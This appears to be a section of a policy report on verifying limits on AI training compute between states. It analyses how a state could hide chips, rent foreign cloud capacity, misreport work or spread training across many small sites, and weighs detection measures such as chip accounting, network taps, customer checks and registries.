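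All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If State A is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They also say that researchers have barely studied active concealment. Horinger is a poor guide to hidden sites, because Epoch estimated its size partly from Huawei's own disclosures.

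### Military sites closed to inspectors

A military site doesn't need to be disguised, because its location is already known and inspectors can't go in. But it still needs chips, and getting them delivered is the tightest bottleneck on this route. If the factories' records are accurate, chips that disappear into a base will show up as a gap between the number made and the number accounted for, just as other hidden chips would.

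The site's power supply and cooling also limit how many chips it could run. If a base could supply at most 5 megawatts to computers, it could run about 5,000 H100s. Inspectors could add that maximum to State A's unaccounted stock without going inside. This would overstate the chip count of an honest state whose base used that power for radar or workshops, but it would give the state a reason to offer better evidence.

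Scher and Thiergart's location hardware might help, since it can confirm roughly where a chip is without showing anyone the building. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, a state could switch off or disconnect its chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that it had done so. The inspectors would need access to the chips, so the military would probably have to move them off the base first.

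### State A's objective

Inspectors won't get State A's unaccounted stock down to zero. They need to show that it is too small to finish a run before they find it and the other parties respond. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s at 40 per cent of full speed. If inspectors take $d$ days to find the chips and the other parties need $r$ days to respond, the limit is

$$U < \frac{2.9 \times 10^6}{d + r}.$$

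The earlier limit of 24,000 chips assumed that inspectors would notice within 30 days, which is far too optimistic for a hidden site. If inspectors repeat the full balance and search once a year, and are assumed to find the chips by then, detection takes up to 365 days. Adding 90 days to respond brings the total to 455 days and lowers the limit to about 6,400 chips, or 3 per cent of State A's declared and hidden chips together.

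The table shows how long the run would take if different shares of State A's total were unaccounted for, with 200,000 H100-equivalents declared in each case.

| Unaccounted share of the total | H100-equivalents | Days to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 1,432 |
| 3% | 6,200 | 468 |
| 5% | 10,500 | 275 |
| 22% (share of the world's stock that Epoch could not trace to an owner) | 57,300 | 50 |
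| 33% (Epoch's central estimate of the smuggled share in China) | 100,000 | 29 |

The inspectors must also allow for errors in their own count. Suppose the books show 2,000 chips missing, with a standard error of 3,000. For 90 per cent confidence, inspectors add 1.28 standard errors, which gives an upper limit of about 5,800, and State A passes. With a standard error of 4,000, the upper limit is about 7,100, and State A fails. So the count has to be accurate to within about 1.7 per cent of State A's declared stock. Epoch's error over Oracle's chips was about 5 per cent of the world total, though an inspectorate with access to invoices should do better.

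Satellites can't make up for a poor count, because a site with 6,400 H100s would draw about 6.4 megawatts, which falls in the gap in Clymer's sample. Inspectors also can't find smuggled chips in State A's own import records, so they need a worldwide balance to show which chips left a factory and never reached a declared site. For chips tracked since manufacture, they could plausibly meet the 6,400 limit. For chips sold earlier, a worldwide remainder of a million is about 150 times that limit, and inspectors would have to trace the sales to State A one by one.

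The limit is much lower for the second end point, an equally capable model. State A would need only $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of new training if it used the threefold better algorithm and the open-weight model from the earlier example. The limit would then be about 1,300 H100-equivalents, which would draw 1.3 megawatts and could be cooled by the sort of chillers found on a supermarket.

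## Rented computing and undeclared work in declared data centres

State A could also train its model on chips that inspectors already know about. It might rent them in another country, where the register lists the chips but not who is using them. Or it might use its own declared chips and misreport the work. No chips go missing on either route, so the factory records and satellites would show nothing unusual.

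State A could also rent computing, without waiting for a new data centre or smuggled chips. Its run needs 10,000 H100-equivalents for 289 days, or about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, that would cost about 140 million dollars.

### What cloud providers know about their customers

A cloud provider has to know what it is renting out to bill for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes billing records as a ready-to-use monitoring tool. These records show the type of chip, the hours used, how the chips were connected, and how much power and network capacity they used. But they don't cover chips a company owns and runs itself, and each provider has records only of its own customers.

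The customer named on the bill may be an intermediary. Banks deal with this through "know your customer" checks, and cloud providers could do the same by verifying a customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If State A rented 10,000 H100-equivalents, a warning at a tenth of its limit would come after 29 days.

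The United States briefly had rules of this kind. An executive order of October 2023 required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also required reports on clusters with fast networks and a peak speed above $10^{20}$ operations a second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is workable, although nobody tested the reports against a customer determined to deceive.

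How useful the records are also depends on who is cheating. If a company in State A rents chips from a domestic provider without its government's knowledge, the provider's records are good evidence. If the government itself is cheating, it can order a domestic provider to falsify them. It has less power over a foreign provider, though that provider may want to protect a large customer.

### Chinese companies in foreign data centres

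Most documented cases involve China. US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but for several years they could apparently still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

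The best-described case is INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. According to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the company gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a contract worth around 100 million dollars. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. If each chip had the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, the cluster could have finished State A's run in roughly 500 days.

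Larger companies reportedly did the same. Telepolis also repeats allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models in rented data centres in South-East Asia. ServerNews' *Безоблачно* cites reports that ByteDance rented Nvidia chips from Oracle, and that Chinese companies had used Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds since at least 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, the US government alleged in late 2026 that another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres.

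These accounts are second-hand, and some are only allegations. They are also a poor guide to how easily inspectors could find a forbidden rental, because the customers thought they were acting legally and had less reason to hide. But they show that operators in third countries will buy thousands of chips to serve one foreign customer. An order placed for a particular customer is useful evidence because it exists before training starts.

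NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling to operators that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A percentage limit does little to restrict large operators, because one with 20,000 H100s could rent 10,000 to a single Chinese customer and stay within it.

### The law on remote access

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no chips, software or technology. Its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the rule a significant change from the earlier advice.

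Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide certain companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. State A's run would take more than ten years on a cluster of that size.

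Several details would be useful in an AI agreement too. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the total across linked data centres, and that renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid it. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already in place, so an operator needs permission if it starts using them to serve a restricted company. Operators that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.

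BIS also began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted US-based companies. This ended most of the licence-free trade that had made Malaysia and Singapore convenient for smugglers.

BIS will consider each licence application individually, so the rule is not a ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows its users. Someone would have to verify that an exempt cluster was really running one, which customer checks can't do.

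Its legal basis is also uncertain. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act. The act would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. BIS had argued for the bill, which suggests it doubted its existing powers, but it now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals.

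The Senate had not passed the bill by late November. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that lawmakers had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence package, and it did not list this one. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

Some host countries are considering their own requirements. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). These disclosures would help inspectors count chips but wouldn't identify the customers. As for how customers use the chips, Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on developers' own figures for training compute and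 have no independent technical way to check them.

### One run divided among several providers

A customer could keep each contract below a reporting limit by dividing a training run among several providers. This resembles structuring, in which money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to find divided runs using data that cloud providers mostly already have.

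They consider three forms of structuring. A customer could train in stages, passing the unfinished model from one contract to the next. It could train on several clusters at once and exchange updates between them. Or it could disguise training as other work, such as serving a finished model or forecasting the weather.

Seferis and Fist's method first classifies each job by its total computing, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers, with a threshold for each. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, a job above one or two counts as "potentially training", and a job below all three counts as something else. For a legal limit of $10^{26}$ operations, they suggest a total-computing threshold of $10^{24}$, so that inspectors also see jobs that could be pieces of a larger run.

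The second step adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. Jobs that follow one another count together, and so do simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a certain amount of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, the provider refers the customer for inspection. The speed limit is low enough that a frontier run kept below it would take at least three or four years. For State A's limit, the speed limit is about $10^{18}$ FLOP a second, or some 2,600 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed.

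Suppose State A rented 10,000 H100s from four providers in turn, for 72 days each. Each contract would use only a quarter of $10^{26}$ FLOP. But 10,000 H100s run at about four times the speed limit, so the first provider would refer State A for inspection soon after the work began. If inspectors instead waited for the total to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, they would not find out until the run was over.

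Seferis and Fist also argue that a customer cannot get a training job below the thresholds by disguising it with fake activity, because this never reduces the computing, speed or bandwidth that the training needs. The argument works because the thresholds are crude, which also means that large jobs of every kind will exceed them.

They accept the extra inspections so as to miss nothing, and expect few providers and customers to be involved. That may be optimistic, because the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, running at 40 per cent of full speed, could do about 700 jobs of $10^{24}$ FLOP every day. Providers would need to run a cheap automatic check before they sent an inspector to anyone.

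The method rests on five assumptions, which hold to different degrees:

| Assumption | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training | Five companies own most AI computing, but smaller ones could host parts of a divided run |
| Providers record the size, speed and network traffic of each job | They already collect most of this |
| Providers know who their customers are | They have names and payment details, but the final owner can be unclear, as with Megaspeed |
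| Providers share reports on large jobs with each other or a regulator | Only partly in place, and a full system needs the United States, the EU and China to cooperate |
| A developer wants to finish within about 18 months | Likely for a company, less certain for a state |

The assumption about identity matters most, because the second step works on one customer at a time. If State A rented through four seemingly unrelated companies, nobody would add their jobs together until someone traced the companies' ownership.

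Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method would not connect clusters' jobs if the clusters could train a model together while exchanging almost no data. They expected the low-communication methods published so far to leave enough traffic to detect, and said it was unclear whether those methods would scale to frontier models. The experiments they cite date from 2023 and 2024 and used only four servers with eight chips each.

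### Adding up the work of declared chips

Misuse of State A's own chips is harder to check than renting, because the owner, the cloud provider and the government may all be on the same side. State A could describe a training run as inference or report it as smaller than it was. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference because, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes, it consists largely of running the model on tasks and scoring its attempts.

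One way to check for undeclared work is to account for a data centre's chip-hours. The owner lists every job and the chip-hours it used. Inspectors compare the total with the chip-hours available, allowing for time when chips were idle or under repair. Any chip-hours left over went to unexplained work.

Each entry must also be accurate, or an owner could hide undeclared work by adding its hours to those reported for legitimate jobs. Baker and colleagues would therefore have secure computers repeat parts of the declared work and estimate how many chip-hours it should have taken. Sensors such as power meters would separately estimate how much computing the data centre did in total.

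Nobody can yet make these estimates precisely enough. The chip-hours a job takes depend partly on how well programmers wrote its code. If inspectors overestimated the needs of honest jobs by 10 per cent of State A's yearly capacity, the error would leave room for a run of about $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Baker and colleagues list this kind of modelling among the open research problems, along with ways to spot code or data designed to mislead a partial rerun. Ansari writes that inspectors can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation by power readings alone, and found no published false alarm rates for such readings.

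Counting operations inside the chip would be more direct. Nvidia's H100s already have counters, but these are meant for finding faults, and someone with access to the chip's firmware could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, accounting for a chip's operations has to rely mostly on devices outside the chip.

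Understating the size of a training run leaves a smaller discrepancy in the account than omitting the run. Suppose State A trained a model with $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and listed the run at $9 \times 10^{25}$, just below the level it must declare. The difference is about 21 million chip-hours, or 1.2 per cent of a year's total. An account accurate to 2 per cent would not reveal it. Inspectors would have to check the records of that run, from its starting weights to the finished model.

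### Taps and recomputation

Inspectors can check what the chips produced by recording the data that enters and leaves them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device called a network tap on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the data itself.

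In June 2026 Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, set out how a complete system might work. Suppose a user sends a question to a model in one of State A's data centres. The check would go as follows:

1. The tap hashes the question and the answer as they pass, along with all the other traffic on the cable. The hashes go to the inspectors, and the data centre keeps the data.
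2. The owner writes a list of which stretches of traffic belong to which job.
3. Some time later, the inspectors pick a stretch at random. The owner has to bring the original data into a sealed computing room on the site.
4. Computers in the room confirm that the data matches the hashes, then run the declared model on the same question and compare the answers.
5. They also check whether the job was of a permitted kind. Only the verdict leaves the room.

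An owner that can't produce data matching the hashes has failed the check outright. If the model gives a different answer, the result is more ambiguous, because the cause could be a false entry or a technical fault.

Rerunning a computation can produce a slightly different answer even when the work was declared truthfully, because chips round numbers in different ways. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding exactly. Inspectors could then investigate any mismatch instead of tolerating small ones, which might let undeclared results leave the cluster unnoticed.

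*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes an approach in which inspectors measure how well a permitted computation predicts each piece of the output. The match doesn't have to be perfect, but better predictions leave less room for hidden results.

A fairly small random sample can reveal false labelling. If 4 per cent of State A's listed chip-hours carried false labels, checking 57 at random would have a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one, assuming that the rerun always exposes a false label. Cankaya nevertheless expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day, partly because he also wants to verify bans on particular uses, such as fraud.

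But a chip can do undeclared work without sending anything out at the time. Every answer that passed the tap might be genuine even if a tenth of the chips were doing undeclared work. Recomputation shows that the listed jobs are real, but verifiers still need the computing account to show that the list is complete.

How much detail the records need depends on what the agreement forbids. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the FLOP used in training or the share of chips used for inference, reveal too little about covert work, so the records should identify every pass through a model. That makes sense for an agreement that controls which models people may run and for what purposes. State A's agreement limits only the size of training runs, so an accurate account and a sample of reruns might be enough.

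### What confidentiality costs

Most of this machinery is needed only because State A won't let inspectors copy its logs. It refuses because the logs contain its companies' models and code and their customers' private data. Cankaya assumes that the inspectors may be working for a rival government that wants to steal this information.

He also assumes that neither side will trust a chip made by the other. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by his account they succeeded only with extremely simple devices. His design therefore has each side bring its own computers to the sealed room. Both sets receive the same data, and no verdict leaves the room until their results agree. Glass splitters copy the signals so that each side can see exactly what the other's devices send, and inspectors can check the glass under a microscope.

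The equipment may be the cheaper part of monitoring. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent of its construction and equipment cost, and that taps on the much busier cables inside would cost between 0.2 and 1.5 per cent. His target for the whole system is less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. All these figures are for a system that exists only as a draft design.

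The site also needs guards, cameras and random inspections, because a tap misses any traffic sent through a cable that bypasses it. The owner has to store the site's traffic, or be able to recreate it exactly, for as long as inspectors may ask for it.

A less obvious problem is that inspectors who see only a verdict can't tell at once whether a mismatch came from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing a little more, to follow until they find the cause. Every step uses up warning time. If the parties needed 30 days to rule out a fault, they would have only about 60 days left to respond to a run on 24,000 chips.

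Even a failed check can leak information. If the inspectors' computers were programmed to give a wrong answer, the resulting interruption would pass one bit to the inspectors. The parties would have to limit the number of faults and investigate when one side exceeded the limit.

### Two objectives for State A

For rented chips, inspectors could aim for a 90 per cent chance of identifying the final user of any rental of 750 H100-equivalents or more within 30 days of its start. This threshold comes from the US rule. To match a hidden site of 10,000 chips, State A would need at least 14 rentals below the threshold, all running for 289 days, and each would leave a contract and payment records. Providers should also add up smaller rentals that have the same final owner. The objective has to apply in every country that hosts large data centres, because State A can choose where to rent.

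The objective for declared chips is a share of their working time. State A's 200,000 H100-equivalents provide 200,000 × 8,760, or 1.75 billion, chip-hours a year. The share that a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes depends on how efficiently the chips work:

| Share of full speed | Chip-hours for $10^{26}$ FLOP | Share of the year's total |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93 million | 5.3% |
| 40% | 69 million | 4.0% |
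| 50% | 56 million | 3.2% |
| 60% | 46 million | 2.6% |

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests accounting for more than 95 per cent of computation. That isn't enough for State A, because the other 5 per cent would be enough for the whole run with chips working at 40 per cent of full speed. Inspectors should allow for a more efficient run and aim for at least 97.4 per cent. If the parties also divided the limit equally among hidden, rented and declared chips, so that small violations couldn't add up to a large one, the target would rise to 99.1 per cent. No published method comes with evidence that it is that accurate.

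The inspectors would also have to balance the account every month. A run spread evenly over the year would use about 8,000 of State A's chips, and a gap found in the first month's account would leave about 11 months to respond. But if State A used all 200,000 chips, it could finish the run in two weeks, before the first monthly account was due.

Better accounting can't solve that problem, but the parties could limit how many declared chips share a fast network. With a maximum of 24,000 chips, a run confined to one network would last long enough for the parties to respond to a warning in the first 30 days. The limit would be much less useful if State A could train one model across several networks joined by slower links.

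## Training spread across many small sites

Nine networks of at most 24,000 chips could hold all of State A's 200,000 declared H100-equivalents. If State A could train one model across all nine, the limit on network size would give inspectors almost no extra time. State A could also divide undeclared chips among sites too small for satellites to pick out. A few years ago, ordinary internet connections were far too slow for either plan, but new training methods have cut the data sites must exchange by a factor of thousands.

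*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two uses of these methods. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites. In decentralised training, many independent contributors pool their chips and nobody is in overall charge. State A would use distributed training, though most of the public evidence comes from start-ups attempting decentralised training.

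### Why training normally needs fast links

Most large training runs use data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. At each step, each group computes a gradient, which is a list of proposed changes to the weights, with one number for every weight. The groups average their gradients and apply the result, so their copies are identical when the next step begins. No group can start that step until the slowest group has sent its gradient.

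Splitting training across many chips works inside a data centre because the links between them are fast. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) put these links at hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers. Internet links carry hundreds of mega*bits* a second, roughly a thousandth of the speed between servers.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, over home internet connections if gradients were exchanged at every step. With an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take about eight days. The model needed about 235,000 steps, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

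### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each site train alone for many steps between exchanges. In its simplest form, a round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, $\theta$.
2. Site $r$ trains on its own text for $H$ steps and ends with slightly different weights, $\theta_r$.
3. It calculates its total change, $\Delta_r = \theta - \theta_r$, and sends that to the others.
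4. With $R$ sites, everyone updates the shared weights to $\theta - \frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_r \Delta_r$ and starts again.

The number $\alpha$ sets how far the shared weights move. If $\alpha$ is 1, the new weights are the average of the sites' weights.

Kryś and colleagues give an example in which a step takes 4 seconds and an exchange over the internet takes 60. If the sites exchange after every step, the chips work for 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25 per cent of the time. If they exchange after every 500 steps, the chips work more than 97 per cent of the time.

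Sites can also send less data in each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only the largest 1 in 64 of its changes, using 14 bits for each (2 for the value and 12 for its position) instead of the usual 32. This made each message about 146 times smaller ($64 \times 32/14$). Each site added whatever it left out to its next update, so the information was delayed, not lost. With 30 steps between exchanges, the total data fell by a factor of about 4,400.

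These savings make training less efficient. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and the average of several good solutions may be worse than any of them. Epoch AI estimates from published experiments that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. A naive extrapolation suggests that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as many FLOP as a centralized run to get the same result.

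The loss would be small for State A's nine declared networks. Together, the 200,000 chips would need about two weeks to do $10^{26}$ FLOP wherever they are. Matching the quality of a central run would take about three weeks, which is still far too short for a 90-day response. Inspectors would therefore have to limit the connections between the networks as well as the size of each one. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart suggested capping the data that can leave a group of chips, so that the group can send answers to users but not training updates. Compression has since improved so much that a cap based on ordinary gradients would now be far too loose.

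DiLoCo also requires every site to hold the whole model, which rules out sites with little memory. The alternative is pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next site. The sites must then communicate constantly, so these results need heavy compression too.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pre-training. A site can generate and score the model's attempts at a problem without computing any gradients, and it needs to send back only the attempts and their scores. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model post-trained in this way. If State A could pre-train a model across many sites, it could probably post-train it that way too.

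### The largest completed runs

The FLOP figures for Consilience and Pluralis-8B in this table use the rule of six FLOP per weight per token.

| Model | Date | Weights | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Consilience (first run) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ |
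| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these models. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. Lidin and colleagues report that the model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6 per cent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained centrally on almost twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and *ImportAI 449* likewise compares Covenant-72B to a standard model of 2023 or 2024. Consilience scored 24.2 per cent on the same exam, no better than guessing.

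Pluralis-8B is a much smaller model, but training it was a harder test of the network. Avraham and colleagues trained it over 40 days on 330 contributed machines connected over the internet, mostly with consumer graphics chips. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the run still achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of a centralised run.

Some larger claims don't belong in the table. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a model with 100 billion weights that trained across five American data centres in 2026. His company stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so the run used about one seven-hundredth as much computing as Covenant. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025. It began retraining the model in public in March 2026 and has promised to release the weights and benchmark results, which should make the claim easier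 to judge.

Even Covenant-72B used less than half of MIRI's draft limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP and about a two-hundredth of State A's threshold. Epoch AI found that runs of this kind had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold a year, but that they were still about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs. It doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and start-ups can't gather enough chips. This obstacle matters less in State A's case, since a government can buy the chips.

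### Rahman's simulation

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulates how far a determined developer could get under a draft agreement from MIRI, where Rahman works. The agreement requires anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to register it. The simulated developer is rich and keeps every site below that limit, with only ordinary internet connections. The authorities search for the operation using satellites, power and water records, traffic monitoring and physical inspections.

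The developer has about two years. That figure comes from an Epoch AI formula for the longest run worth starting,

$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I},$$

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. If a run lasts longer than $T$, a rival can start later with better equipment and still finish ahead. At today's growth rates, $T$ is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that an agreement would slow progress enough to raise it to 740 days, so a successful agreement would also give a cheat more time.

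The simulator multiplies several losses together:

- The sites drift apart between exchanges, which wastes 2 to 10 per cent of the computing.
- Compressed updates are slightly inaccurate, which wastes about 1 per cent.
- Averaging many copies trained on different text is usually the largest loss. It leaves between 15 and 90 per cent of the computing useful.
- If sites share one copy of the model, compressing the data they pass along wastes more.

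The remainder is the size of the central run that would have done the same amount of useful training. Rahman then subtracts more because small sites can't hold large models. Any amount of computing has a best balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text. A developer limited to a small model has to train it on far too much text, with diminishing returns.

The first column below shows compute after the first set of losses, and the last column shows compute after both sets. The raw FLOP figures are the first column divided by the simulator's efficiency.

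| Training achieved (FLOP) | Raw FLOP | Hardware cost | Equivalent well-planned central run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ (slightly exceeded) | $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.6 million | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $10^{25}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ | $31 million | $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ | $441 million | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| $10^{26}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ | $3.8 billion | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ |

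The $10^{26}$ run is therefore equivalent to only about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of well-planned central training. It costs more than 120 times as much as the $10^{25}$ run but gives only about three times as much effective training. At Rahman's prices, an H100 costs about $50,000 with its share of servers and networking, so $3.8 billion would buy 75,000 of them. In a single data centre, they could do $10^{26}$ FLOP in less than six weeks.

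Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as today's frontier. That seems too strong for this run, because developers had already trained at least two models with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP by April 2025. But he may also be underrating the result, because developers often train a small model on extra text to make it cheaper to run, and the simulator counts all that extra training as waste.

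The results also depend on how an agreement counts FLOP. State A's agreement counts raw FLOP, so the $441 million run would break it even though the resulting model would be equivalent to one trained with about an eighth of the threshold. State A gains nothing from efficiency for its first end point and needs far less than $3.8 billion to reach it.

All these estimates go beyond what anyone has tested, and the largest go furthest. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Nobody has completed a run that combines a large model with many sites or machines. Covenant-72B was large but used few sites, and Pluralis-8B used many machines to train a small model. A more cautious assumption about the losses from sharing a model between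 sites reduced the value of one large simulated run by 49 per cent.

The simulation also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text and never has to repeat any. But its original default compression factor of 16 was too pessimistic. Covenant-72B achieved a factor of 146 with almost no loss of quality, and Rahman then raised the default to 150. The finding that small sites can pass the lower thresholds is much more reliable than the estimated cost of any particular run.

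### Which countermeasures might work

Rahman rates six countermeasures by their likely effect on states and on everyone else. These are his judgements, not results of the simulation.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
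| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium |

He rejects the last two. In the simulation, cutting each site's connection from 100 to 10 megabits a second raises the cost of a $10^{25}$ run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But inspectors don't know where the sites are, so they would have to slow everyone's internet. Capping the connections of a declared data centre, as Scher and Thiergart propose, is much more practical because inspectors know which cables to check. Traffic monitoring fails because most traffic is encrypted and each site may use less bandwidth than an average American household connection provides.

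A chip registry works better because it doesn't depend on finding the sites. Spreading a run out wastes computing, so the developer needs more chips than for a central run and leaves more chips unaccounted for. The registry is weakest on old chips, which lack the hardware to prove their location. Newer training methods can mix different kinds of chip, so a developer trying to evade the registry could add untracked old ones to a run.

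Whistleblowing also becomes more likely as the number of sites grows, because someone has to install and repair the equipment at each one. If 1,000 people know enough to report the operation, and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report is more than 99 per cent. If fear of the government cuts each person's chance to 0.01 per cent, the chance of any report falls to about 10 per cent. Rahman sees jurisdiction as the main weakness, since a programme run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another government's operation. The United States already pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, but an informant inside a foreign government's programme would need protection as well as money.

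Rahman's main addition to the MIRI draft is a memory limit. The draft measures clusters only by speed, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can stay below the limit while holding a fairly large model. Rahman would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would shrink the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. To reach the same model quality, the developer would need about five times as many sites, and a $10^{25}$ run would cost roughly 50 per cent more. Ordinary research workstations and eight-chip servers would stay exempt.

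MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the same research, said the change would nearly double the cost and close the loophole. The later paper makes a weaker claim and says evasion would still be possible. A state that can afford $31 million can probably afford $46 million, so the extra sites matter more than the extra cost. Each extra site adds purchases and staff that someone might notice.

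Ordinary intelligence work can track the chip purchases. Rahman thinks it would be easy to detect a private company in a market economy spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips. He also recommends inspecting suspected sites simultaneously, because evidence from one site may lead to the others and the training run may continue after losing a single site.

### Reasons for caution

Kryś and colleagues were less alarmed in July 2025. They pointed out that the new methods change how a developer can use computing power but don't reduce the amount needed. Large companies can adopt any improvement too and will still have more chips, so they should keep their lead, and export controls on chips should remain useful. The decentralised models of the time also scored worse than centrally trained models of similar size. They accepted that splitting a training run into parallel parts had become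 much more feasible but were unsure whether anyone would try it.

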